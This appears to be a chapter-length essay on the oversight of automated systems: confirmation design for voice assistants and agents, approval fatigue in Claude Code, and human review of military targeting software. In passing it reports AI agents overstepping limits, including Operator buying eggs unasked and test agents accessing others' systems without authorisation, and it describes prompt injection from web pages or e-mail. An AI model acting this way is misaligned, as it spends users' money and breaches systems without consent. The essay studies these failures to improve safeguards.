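A trading program does little except send and cancel orders, so a firm can contain it with a few numerical limits. A voice assistant may play a song, buy coffee and unlock a door, and no single limit suits all three. If it never asked for confirmation, it could spend money because it misheard a word, but if it asked before every action, people would stop using it or stop listening to the question. The owner has to decide which kinds of action need confirmation, and it helps to have some idea of where a request can go wrong.

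### From a spoken request to an action

Suppose someone at home says "Alexa, order more coffee."

| Step | What the software does | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Wake word | The speaker checks sound on the device itself, and starts listening for a command when it detects "Alexa" | A voice on television says something similar |
| 2. Transcription | The company's servers turn the recording into text | "Coffee" becomes "toffee" |
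| 3. Interpretation | A program works out what the speaker wants | "More" could mean the same coffee again or a bigger bag |
| 4. Choice of service | It picks a shop and an account | It charges a flatmate's card |
| 5. Action | It sends the order | A slow connection makes it send the order twice |
| 6. Reply | It tells the speaker what it did | It says "Done" and leaves out the product and the price |

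A mistake at one step usually carries through the remaining steps, because each program treats the previous one's output as correct. If each of the first five steps is right 98% of the time and errors are independent, the request is handled correctly about 90% of the time (0.98<sup>5</sup>). The reply is often the user's first chance to notice a mistake, which they can't do if it says only "Done".

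In the original Alexa, Siri and Google Assistant, the third step matched the words to a fixed list of commands with blanks to fill, such as "set a timer for [minutes]". If nothing matched, the assistant apologized or searched the web. The fixed list frustrated users but kept most mistakes small, because a command usually did one thing.

A language model can turn a loose request into a multi-step plan. Alexa+, which Amazon launched in 2025, runs on models from Amazon and Anthropic. According to Engadget's *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about*, it works through groups of tools that Amazon calls "experts", and connects to services such as Ticketmaster, OpenTable and Uber. In principle, it can arrange a whole evening by buying concert tickets, reserving a table and booking a car. If that takes twelve steps, each 98% reliable, all twelve will succeed only 78% of the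 time.

The order of the steps matters too. An assistant that buys the tickets first may find every restaurant nearby is full. It is safer to check that everything is available, make the bookings the user can cancel, and buy the non-refundable tickets last. The assistant then needs to ask the user only one question, just before it buys the tickets.

### What the assistants could do by late 2026

Alexa is a clear example of an assistant that can spend its user's money. CNA's *Amazon rolls out text-based shopping through Alexa* reports that in November 2026 Amazon began letting some invited US customers shop by text message and have Alexa complete the purchase. Alexa can also change how often a regular delivery comes and where the driver leaves it. UA.News' *Amazon adds more than 100 shopping features to Alexa* relays Amazon's claims that more than 400 million people had used Alexa for shopping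 in the past 12 months, and that the number using its "agentic" features had grown eightfold since the start of the year. Without the starting number, the growth figure doesn't show how many people use those features.

Amazon is also connecting Alexa to more of the home. The Echo Dot released in October has a built-in hub for lights, locks and thermostats (Amazon, 2026). A more expensive speaker has a camera that can recognise a cereal box so that the user can reorder it. Engadget notes that many early users found Alexa+ inconsistent and had to double-check its work.

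Google decided in 2025 to replace Google Assistant on most phones with Gemini, its language-model assistant. In February 2026, it said Gemini would start ordering rides and food through a few apps on some new phones. Apple announced in January 2026 that it would base a more personal version of Siri on Google's Gemini models.

### False starts and bad answers

The best measurements of accidental activation are several years old. For *When Speakers Are All Ears* (2020), Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues played 134 hours of television dialogue to seven smart speakers and filmed them to see when their lights came on without the wake word. The highest rate was 0.95 false activations an hour. The worst speaker in the American tests, which ran Microsoft's Cortana, lit up wrongly at 54 different points, or about once every two and a half hours of dialogue. Newspapers repeated a figure of up to 19 a day,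 which came from preliminary findings that the team later replaced.

Most of these false activations occurred in fewer than a quarter of the repeat tests, so an owner can't simply learn which phrases to avoid. Changing the wake word may not help either. *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (2020) counted 99 accidental triggers for "Alexa" and 43 for "Echo", which Amazon's speakers also accept. But Dubois and colleagues found that an older Echo Dot misfired more often when set to "Echo" than to "Alexa".

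A false activation can send a private conversation to a company's servers. Google agreed to pay $68 million to settle a lawsuit over such recordings, and Apple agreed to pay $95 million in a similar case about Siri (Thubron, *Google agrees to $68 million settlement in voice assistant eavesdropping lawsuit*). Both companies denied wrongdoing. Google's settlement was still a proposal at the August 2026 claim deadline (Weaver, 2026, *Google Assistant $68M settlement claim deadline is here*).

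A false activation can cause a purchase only if the next words sound like an order. This happened in January 2017, after a six-year-old in Texas used her family's Echo to order a dollhouse and four pounds of biscuits. A television presenter in San Diego repeated her request on air, and viewers complained that their own speakers had tried to order dollhouses.

Software agents have made unwanted purchases even without mishearing a command. In February 2025 a *Washington Post* columnist asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, to find cheap eggs, but not to buy them. Operator bought a dozen without asking, for $31.43 including delivery and a tip, although OpenAI had designed it to ask before making a purchase.

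A voice assistant's bad advice can do more harm than a bad purchase. In December 2021 Alexa suggested, as a "challenge", that a ten-year-old girl touch a coin to the exposed prongs of a plug. It had taken the idea from a web page that warned against it. Amazon said it had corrected the error.

Bickmore and colleagues (2018), in *Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information*, tested medical answers more systematically by giving 54 people problems to put to Siri, Alexa or Google Assistant in their own words, then asking what they would do next. One problem concerned a headache in someone with asthma and a nut allergy who was taking a blood thinner. The participants chose an action in 168 of 394 tasks. A doctor and a pharmacist judged that 49 of those actions could have harmed a patient and 27 could have killed one.

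Nobody acted on the answers, and the judges rated the worst that could happen in situations the researchers had written to be risky, so the figures are weak evidence of how dangerous an ordinary question is. They are more useful for showing where the errors arose. In 13 of the 44 harmful cases the researchers analysed, the person asked a complete and correct question and got wrong or partial information. In four more, the assistant failed on the full question, so the person tried again with fewer details and would have acted on an answer that didn't account for the missing ones.

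Alexa failed at about 92% of its tasks, according to *Can the Use of Siri, Alexa, and Google Assistant for Medical Information* (2019), a review of the study. It gave significantly fewer potentially harmful answers, because it gave so few answers at all. Siri, which usually displayed a list of web pages, completed 78% of its tasks. Language models now answer medical questions far better, but Bean and colleagues' experiment showed that much of that accuracy can disappear when members of the public consult them.

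### Act, undo, confirm or refuse

An owner or designer can use four questions to decide which actions need approval. Each question should be about the worst plausible misunderstanding of the request, because the request itself is usually harmless.

1. Can somebody reverse the action, and how quickly?
2. What could a mistake cost before anyone reverses it?
3. Who would bear that cost?
4. Does the speaker have the authority to ask for this, and can the software tell?

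Zheng and colleagues point out that a coding agent can save changes to a system that keeps every earlier version, so somebody can restore the old one. But an agent can't take back commands it has sent to a chemical plant.

The answers lead to one of four responses. The software should *act* at once if a mistake is trivial and anyone can reverse it. It should *act with undo* if the cost is small and capped, and somebody has time to cancel. It should *confirm* if the action is expensive or hard to reverse and the speaker is entitled to ask for it. It should *refuse* if it can't establish that the speaker is entitled to ask, or if the risk would be unacceptable even with confirmation.

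| Request | Can somebody reverse it? | Cost of a mistake | Who bears it | Does it matter who spoke? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play music | Yes, at once | A moment's annoyance | People in earshot | Hardly | Act |
| Reorder groceries | Yes, until the shop packs them | The price of the basket | Whoever pays | Yes, for a large order | Act with undo below a cap, otherwise confirm |
| Unlock a door | Anyone can relock it, but an intruder may already be inside | Theft or injury | Everyone in the home | Yes | Refuse by voice alone, and confirm on an authorised person's phone |
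| Send money | Often not | The whole sum | The account holder | Yes | Confirm the recipient and amount on the phone, and refuse above a limit |

#### Groceries

If 3% of reorders contain a mistake and cancelling one takes a minute, undoing mistakes takes the household an average of 1.8 seconds per order, while a spoken confirmation takes perhaps five seconds every time. Letting people cancel an order is therefore better than asking them to confirm it, provided somebody notices the mistake. To make that more likely, the software should send the items, the price and a cancel button to the phone of the person who pays.

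The account needs a daily or weekly spending cap as well as a cap on each order, because twenty $50 orders would each pass a $60 cap and together cost $1,000. Changes to the delivery address need confirmation even though they cost nothing, because a wrong address would misdirect every later order.

#### The door

A confirmation shows that somebody wants the action, but not that they are entitled to it. A stranger who shouts "unlock the front door" through an open window can also shout "yes". A spoken PIN is better, but everyone in earshot learns it. A fingerprint or face check on a resident's phone shows both that the person wants the door unlocked and that they are entitled to unlock it. Locking the door is much less risky, so the assistant can do that for anyone who asks.

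#### Money

The same calculation that favours undo for groceries favours asking first for money transfers. If 3% of $200 transfers went to the wrong person and never came back, the average loss would be $6 per transfer, which outweighs the five seconds it takes to check. The question should include the details that could be wrong, as in "Send $200 to Daniel Price, whom you have never paid before?" If the assistant only asks "Are you sure?", the user has no details to check, and the answer depends only on how impatient they are.

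The same scheme applies to medical advice, because a person cannot undo swallowing a pill. An assistant can explain what a drug is for without asking anything. If someone asks what to take with a blood thinner, it should refer them to a pharmacist. If someone describes a swollen face and trouble breathing, it should tell them to call an ambulance.

### What happens when software asks about everything

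If a cautious owner chose to confirm every action, a household of four people who each make ten requests a day would face 40 confirmations a day, or 14,600 a year. If one request in 1,000 would do real harm, the household would answer "yes" 999 times for each time it should answer "no". Requiring confirmation only for orders, locks and payments would reduce the total to about 1,100 a year if these made up three of the 40 daily requests.

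In an office of 20 people whose agents each propose 100 actions a day, the staff would get 2,000 approval prompts a day. That is one per person about every five minutes of an eight-hour day, usually in the middle of other work.

People soon stop reading prompts like these. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue". They stop because the answer is nearly always yes, the prompts look alike, and each one delays something the person wants done. A careless "yes" also saves time immediately and usually does no harm, so people learn to give it. The Citigroup trader who dismissed 711 warnings had the same problem.

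Claude Code is an agent that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of its requests for permission to take an action, but reject 39% of the whole plans it presents for approval. Most single commands are probably harmless, so the 97% doesn't prove that people are careless. But the contrast suggests that people think harder about a few large decisions than about many small ones.

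The company also had an outside firm run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During a coding session, the firm replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A separate program that automatically reviews each command and blocks risky ones stopped 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

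For this kind of error, having a person click through prompts added almost nothing to the automatic check. The testers caught only six commands that the check missed, so using both would have stopped 943 commands and raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that stop less often, and the testers had less to lose than real users because they weren't working on their own projects. Software developer Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about the article, accepts that constant approval doesn't keep people safe. But Willison notes that the automatic check let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and wants more independent confirmation of the company's security claims. At that rate, if one in 1,000 of the imaginary office's 2,000 daily actions were dangerous, the check would miss about one a week. Anthropic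 itself advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### How people supervise agents in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people oversee agents in ordinary use. Newer users of Claude Code let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages) compared with 5% for new users.

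Anthropic interprets this as people no longer approving each step and instead watching for trouble. In Feng and colleagues' terms, the user shifts from approver towards observer. Anthropic's interpretation is plausible, but there are other explanations. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some people may only have been slow to find the setting that changes this. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

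The reasons for interrupting suggest that much of this supervision concerns the quality of the work. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32% of cases), and another 17% of interruptions came because the software was slow or doing too much. The figures do not show how many harmful actions people stopped or missed.

The software also stops on its own to ask questions. On the hardest tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. It offered a choice between approaches in 35% of its stops and sought approval for an action in only 11%. These questions can't help when the software is confidently wrong, as Operator apparently was about the eggs.

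Whether a person can supervise by watching depends on how long the work lasts. Half of all turns took less than about 45 seconds, which is short enough to follow. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes by January 2026, up from under 25 minutes the previous autumn. Few people would watch a screen closely for that long.

Anthropic also looked at 998,481 actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. It estimated that 80% came from agents with some safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and that 73% had a person involved in some way. Only 0.8%, or about 8,000 actions, looked irreversible, such as sending an e-mail to a customer. These are the actions that most need a confirmation. Claude made the estimates and tended to report human involvement where there was none, so the true figure is probably below 73%.

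Nearly half of these actions were in software engineering, where people can test the result and restore an earlier version. A grocery order or a bank transfer is harder to test and undo. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that the automatic check would replace step-by-step approval as the default in most of its Claude apps, although the figures it had published came from coding. A household or office that adopts such a default should still identify which of its actions can't be undone and require confirmation for them.

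### A domain with no map

An assistant's operating domain is everything its accounts and network connections can reach. This is much harder to define than the domain of Uber's test cars, which the company could confine to roads it had mapped. Access to an e-mail inbox, for example, is often enough to reset the passwords of shops and other services that use the address. The domain can also grow without the owner deciding anything, as when a supplier adds a new service.

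Testing every combination of actions is impractical. An assistant connected to 20 services with five actions each has 100 possible actions and a million possible three-step plans. Amazon claims that Alexa+ works with tens of thousands of services and devices.

People also disagree about what an agent may do. A customer may give a shopping agent permission to use their Amazon account, but Amazon may not want the agent in its store. CNA reports that Amazon blocked Meta's shopping agent, accusing it of entering without authorization and storing customers' login details. In March 2026 Amazon won a court order against a similar agent from Perplexity, but an appeals court overturned the order in August, and the case continues.

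An assistant may also follow instructions in a web page or e-mail as if they came from its user. No authorised speaker has requested the resulting action, so the assistant should refuse it or ask the user. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that in 2026 their agents accessed other organisations' computer systems without authorisation during tests.

Since nobody can list everything an assistant might try, it is safer to limit what its accounts can do. Willison favours running agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm if someone misdirected them. A household can similarly give the assistant a prepaid card with $150 on it, a short list of approved shops, and no access to the main e-mail account. The assistant could still order the wrong coffee, but the card doesn't hold enough for it to send $5,000 to a stranger. An office can give an agent its own login that can read customer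 records but not change them, and that expires when the job is finished.

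## Approving the recommendations of command-and-control software

Command-and-control software usually can't fire anything. It proposes a target or a plan, and an officer approves or rejects it. A spending cap or a restricted login, which would contain a shopping agent, therefore does little. Because nobody can undo a strike, the officer's review has to work before the order goes out. How much protection it gives depends on how long the officer has and what evidence they can see.

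### From sensor data to an order

Suppose a drone films a truck that may be carrying a rocket launcher. Software can help at five points before an aircraft attacks it.

1. **Fusing reports.** The software compares the video with radar tracks, intercepted radio signals and earlier sightings, and works out which of them concern the same truck. If it merges reports about two trucks, a delivery van can inherit the history of a launcher.
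2. **Identifying the object.** An image classifier labels the truck "rocket launcher" and attaches a confidence score.
3. **Ranking the options.** The software places the truck above or below other possible targets, using priorities that the commander has set.
4. **Assigning forces.** It looks for an aircraft with a suitable weapon, enough fuel and a safe route.
5. **Drafting the plan.** It sets out the timing, the refuelling and the orders for staff to approve.

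The officer who approves an attack may see only the software's result, such as a symbol on a map or a line in a ranked list. If the software matches reports correctly nine times in ten and labels objects correctly nine times in ten, and the errors are independent, it gets both right about 81% of the time. A display that shows only the 90% figure for labeling leaves out about half of the 19% chance of error.

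### Planning an air operation in an hour

In a 2016 study, the Defense Science Board described air planning as a process of several days. The central step was producing the master air attack plan, which matches aircraft to targets. For a large operation, the board reported, this took 12 hours and as many as 40 to 50 people. They worked largely by hand, with a separate computer model for each type of aircraft or weapon effect, and had to finish 24 hours before the missions began so that others could turn the plan into detailed orders.

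Commanders had already found ways around this timetable. In Afghanistan, forces cut the time between identifying a target and destroying it to under 20 minutes. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, aircraft took off without a target and received one in flight, and almost 80% of the targets they struck came from outside the formal process. The Board feared that a stronger enemy would start one plan to draw an American response, then switch to another when it was too late for the Americans to adapt. It proposed research into software that could produce a new plan within an hour of target selection and keep revising it in the background. It said that the tools didn't exist and that better tools would not be enough without changes to staffing and workflow.

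If 45 people spend 12 hours on a plan, they do 540 hours of work, but in one hour they can do only 45. Much of the difference may be tedious copying between systems, but during some of that time a planner might notice that a target is next to a hospital. An organisation that wants the faster plan has to decide who will notice that instead.

To address such worries, the Board said that any autonomy must sit inside a command regime with objectives, methods and "express limitations". Only people could change the mission's parameters or its *rules of engagement*, the orders that govern when forces may use weapons. Written limits on planning software could specify the area it covers, the kinds of target it may propose, the maximum age of its evidence and the rank of the person who approves its proposals. The software could then rank bridges that a commander had listed as targets, but it couldn't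 add power stations to the list. The Board also wanted autonomous systems to keep an understandable, unalterable record of the reasoning behind their decisions.

### How long a reviewer has

The time available for each recommendation follows from a simple formula:

seconds per recommendation = 3,600 × reviewers × share of each hour spent reviewing ÷ recommendations per hour

Four reviewers who each spend 50 minutes of the hour on this work have 12,000 seconds between them. Whether that is enough depends on what they have to verify. For a proposed strike on a building, a fairly quick check might include these steps, with illustrative times:

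- Open the original image or report and confirm that it supports the label (two minutes).
- Find out when anyone last saw the target there (one minute).
- Check whether the supporting reports come from separate sources (one minute).
- Look for civilians, protected buildings and friendly forces nearby (three minutes).
- Compare the proposed attack with the rules of engagement (one minute).

These steps take eight minutes, with no allowance for a phone call or a second opinion.

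| Recommendations per hour | Time for each, with four reviewers | Reviewers needed to give each eight minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8 minutes | 4 |
| 60 | 3 minutes 20 seconds | 10 |
| 120 | 1 minute 40 seconds | 20 |
| 600 | 20 seconds | 96 |

At 120 recommendations an hour, the four reviewers could check 25 properly and would have to leave the other 95 unchecked. More likely, they would shorten each check, probably by no longer opening the original evidence, which takes time and usually confirms the label. If two people must check each target independently, the time in the middle column halves.

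Averages also don't show how heavy the workload is at the busiest moments. If 25 recommendations arrive at once and the targets may move within 20 minutes, four reviewers can finish only eight of them in time. A headquarters should therefore base its staffing on the busiest 15 minutes it expects, not the daily total.

### What the crew of the Vincennes believed

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Its Aegis combat system, which combines radar tracks and helps the crew direct weapons, had followed the airliner since it took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used.

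The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the ship's recorded data with what the crew remembered.

| | Aegis recordings | What members of the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing throughout | Descending towards the ship |
| Transponder signal | A civilian code | A military code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |

The inquiry thought the military code had probably come from another aircraft, picked up because an operator had left his equipment pointed at the airport while the airliner flew on. It attributed the mistaken altitude reports largely to stress and expectation. Once somebody had called the aircraft an F-14, others interpreted new information to fit that identification. The captain decided to fire less than four minutes after becoming aware of a possible threat.

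In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) treat the case as algorithm aversion, the rejection of a machine's good advice, and write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner. The inquiry supports a narrower claim, that Aegis held the right data. The large displays didn't show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so the crew had to read altitude figures on a small screen and compare them over time. An operator who misreads a number under fire hasn't necessarily rejected the machine's advice. Displaying the word "climbing" beside the track might have helped the crew more than telling them to trust the computer.

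### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence crews accepted wrong information from their software. On 23 March a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, and on 2 April another Patriot missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18. The two incidents killed three airmen.

Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The British board of inquiry found that the criteria for that classification were too broad, because they covered missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. The aircraft also failed to answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself, probably because of a fault on board. The battery was operating on its own and without its full communications equipment, so the crew couldn't easily consult the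 wider air picture. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had focused on recognising generic threats, not on spotting false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had held fire, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

In 2005, a separate Defense Science Board task force criticised the way the Army operated Patriot. The procedure was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This made sense for a heavy missile attack, when hesitation could be fatal. But in Iraq the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles. Even if the software mistook only one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be wrong.

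*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes the shootdowns as a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in a decision aid and continued because the organisation favoured automatic settings. A Patriot crew that followed its training would therefore repeat the software's mistake. To avoid shooting down the Tornado, the battery's crew needed to doubt its display, whereas the crew of the *Vincennes* needed to check its data again to avoid shooting down Flight 655. A general instruction to trust the machine more, or to trust it less, would have helped in one case and done harm in the other.

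### Experiments on automation bias

Horowitz and Kahn also ran the largest experiment on automation bias in a military task, and published the final version in 2024. They recruited 9,000 adults from the general public, 1,000 in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The participants in Russia and China lived in cities.

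Participants learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by features of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft, whose features were partly or wholly hidden. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from what they believed was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers described this adviser as extensively tested or still in testing, and randomly varied whether its recommendation was right. Participants could then keep their first answer or change it.

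Participants changed their answer 23% of the time. When the adviser was an AI, how likely they were to change it depended on their knowledge and experience of AI. Horowitz and Kahn estimated the chance at 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. They concluded that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that people learn its limits as they come to know more about it.

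The pattern is plausible, but changing an answer isn't necessarily automation bias, because the advice was often correct. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than chance, and someone guessing has good reason to accept help. The task was also much simpler than approving a strike. Participants had a few seconds to look for three features in one picture, with no civilians to consider.

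#### Cadets at West Point

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. To isolate real mistakes, they looked at the easier rounds, where a participant could verify the answer from the picture, and at cases where the AI disagreed with the participant's first choice.

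| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements with the AI | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Rejected the AI's right answer | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The cadets followed bad advice less than half as often as the public did, possibly because of their training, but they rejected good advice just as often.

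Training may not explain the difference. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to military training, and the public had three years of exposure to AI between the two surveys. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of practice rounds correct against 52%, though the difference in following bad advice remained after adjusting statistically for this. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that training to reduce automation bias could be effective, but that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

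Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%), while the description made little difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-judged trust, but in the experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Officers who pay attention to test results are an asset if the results are honest, but a supplier's exaggerated claims could mislead them more than other people.

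### The Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System, the best-known American decision-support system, grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to find objects in drone video. The system now combines image recognition with other data to help staff identify targets. In March 2025, NATO bought a version for its operational command.

According to Kahn and colleagues, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match a 2003 targeting cell with about 20 people, where the earlier cell needed more than 2,000 support staff. They also cite reports that US Central Command used Maven in the 2026 war against Iran to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of the hours or days it took before. American forces attacked thousands of targets in a short time.

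These accounts describe speed and staffing but not the quality of review. Faster collection of evidence could give an officer more time to judge each target, while a faster flow of targets could leave less. To tell which happened, an overseer would need the number of recommendations, the number of reviewers and the time each review took.

American doctrine may also be moving towards requiring less human approval. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, describes a revised targeting guide that the Pentagon approved in April without announcing it. The guide calls current systems "human in the loop" because a person initiates the action. It predicts future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the person on the loop. It also says the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems.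 It acknowledges the moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them.

A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. The reply and the guide can both be accurate, since the reply concerns the present and the guide concerns the future. But the promise of a human in the loop is limited to "critical" decisions, so it may not cover choosing among 200 similar vehicles if a commander decides that choice is routine.

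### The dispute over Lavender

The most serious public allegation about review times concerns Lavender, software that the Israeli military used in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* and the Hebrew site Local Call published interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender had at one stage marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army knew the software was wrong in about 10% of cases. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target. According to the journalists, officers often checked only that the target was a man.

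The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently to confirm that it met the requirements of international law and Israeli directives.

Kahn and colleagues discuss the dispute only in a footnote, where they cite later reporting by the *Washington Post* and say they think the claim about seconds-long reviews was probably wrong. On their reading, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. If so, whoever set that threshold made the crucial decision, not the reviewer, but that wouldn't make the threshold acceptable.

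One person checking 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would need about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. At eight minutes each, the work would take about 617 shifts. If the 10% error rate was correct, some 3,700 of the people marked were not militants, and checking whether a target was male would clear only the women among them. These figures don't settle which side is right. Review logs with times and reasons for rejection would be much stronger evidence than either side's description.

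### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It governs how the department develops and uses autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems, and aims to make failures less likely and less damaging. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Breaking Defense reported when the directive was released that it doesn't prohibit any particular weapon.

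The directive's categories depend on who selects the target. Under the 2012 version, which the Federation of American Scientists quotes, a weapon system is autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after somebody has switched it on. The 2023 version keeps essentially the same definition. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, although software may find, identify and prioritise them first. According to Army Recognition's *US DoD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, senior officials must review autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment, unless an exemption applies.

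The same targeting software could fall into any of three positions.

| Arrangement | Likely position under the 2023 text |
|---|---|
| It displays a ranked list, and staff write the orders separately | Outside the directive, since the software isn't a weapon system |
| An approved target passes straight to a launcher | Covered as part of a semi-autonomous weapon, but normally exempt from senior review |
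| It selects a target and fires unless somebody objects | Covered as an autonomous weapon, with senior review unless another exemption applies |

Software that only recommends targets can therefore fall outside the directive, even if officers accept everything it proposes. Whether it does depends on how engineers connect the software to the weapon and who formally selects the target. The directive sets no minimum time for that selection, so a person who approves a target in two seconds has still selected it.

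*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for closing this gap by treating the software *kill chain*, the sequence from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system in its own right. That would match the rules to the software's influence. But it is hard to decide which software to exclude, because weather forecasts and fuel databases also influence strikes. A narrower rule could cover only software that nominates or ranks particular people or objects for attack.

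Whoever approves a strike on the advice of software must still follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. Garamone's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) notes that the directive repeats this duty for people who operate autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. But those rules bind the person who uses the advice, and they don't specify how accurate the software must be or how engineers should test it. Similarly, NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* says the directive doesn't cover the use of AI or specific protocols for testing it.

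The directive may soon change, or may already have changed, so anyone relying on it should check which version is in force. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the department to update it within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. Some Democrats in Congress feared that the update would weaken human input. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published in July while the update was pending, recommended tightening the definitions because people routinely confuse the categories.

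### A decision or a signature

Defenders of software that recommends actions say that it leaves the decision with a person. An officer can refuse, may know something that isn't in the data, and remains answerable for the order. The software may also improve the decision by finding a second photograph or a nearby school that tired staff would have missed. Human planners make mistakes too, and people under pressure can misread good information, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did.

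Critics reply that the officer chooses only from what the software displays and often can't see what it left out. The officer can approve a recommendation with a click but may have to explain a refusal, and refusing lets an enemy escape if the target is real. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, published *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, which places the main danger in this relationship between people and machines rather than in increasingly autonomous technology. A person who relies too heavily on the machine stays in the loop but does little more than approve its recommendations.

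Records can help show which description fits a particular headquarters. Suppose a later investigation finds that 100 of the software's 1,000 recommendations were wrong, and reviewers had rejected 20. Even if every rejection was correct, 80 errors got through. The review stopped at most a fifth of the errors, although every approval may carry an officer's name. A high rejection rate doesn't prove that review is good either, because the experiments found that people often reject correct advice. Somebody therefore has to examine a sample of both approvals and rejections.

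### Choices for the designer

The most direct remedy is to send reviewers fewer recommendations. If four reviewers can together check 25 an hour, the software should send them the 25 that matter most to the commander and keep the rest in a searchable list. Ranking only by the software's confidence would be a mistake, because it would favour confident errors and might rank an urgent but uncertain threat too low. The commander also has to accept that some real targets will wait. Reviewing all 120 recommendations an hour instead would require 20 people on every shift.

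The display should show the evidence and its weaknesses. For the truck, it should show the original video, the time of the last sighting, the reports that disagree, and a separate figure for the chance that the software has mistaken two vehicles for one. It should also show trends, so that nobody has to work out from a column of numbers whether an aircraft is climbing. Experiments with doctors have found that people can follow bad advice even when they have the means to check it, so the designer should plant some errors in the display and watch reviewers use it.

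Requiring a second source guards against a single bad sensor or report. If two sources are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong together only 1% of the time. If both repeat the same intercepted phone call, they will be wrong together 10% of the time. The software should therefore trace each report to its origin and count copies once. Silence shouldn't count as confirmation, because an aircraft that doesn't identify itself may be an enemy or may have a broken transponder, as the Tornado did. But requiring a second source means that a target seen by only one drone may escape before anything else can look at it.

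Reviewers also need to be able to pause the recommendations without first proving the software wrong. As with automatic stops in trading, the designer can set a trigger in advance, such as a backlog that would leave less than eight minutes for each target. New recommendations would then wait, and any that nobody had answered would lapse. An hour's delay usually does little harm when the target is a building that has stood in the same place for years. A Patriot crew facing a possible missile has about a minute, and a pause could kill the people the crew is defending. That crew has to do most of the checking beforehand, when choosing classification criteria, training on false alarms and deciding when to allow automatic fire.

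## Recording harm and assigning responsibility

Someone has to find a harm before anyone can be held responsible for it. Investigators can work backwards from the damage left by a car crash, but a wrong treatment recommendation may leave only a patient who did worse than he might have.

### How many cases it takes

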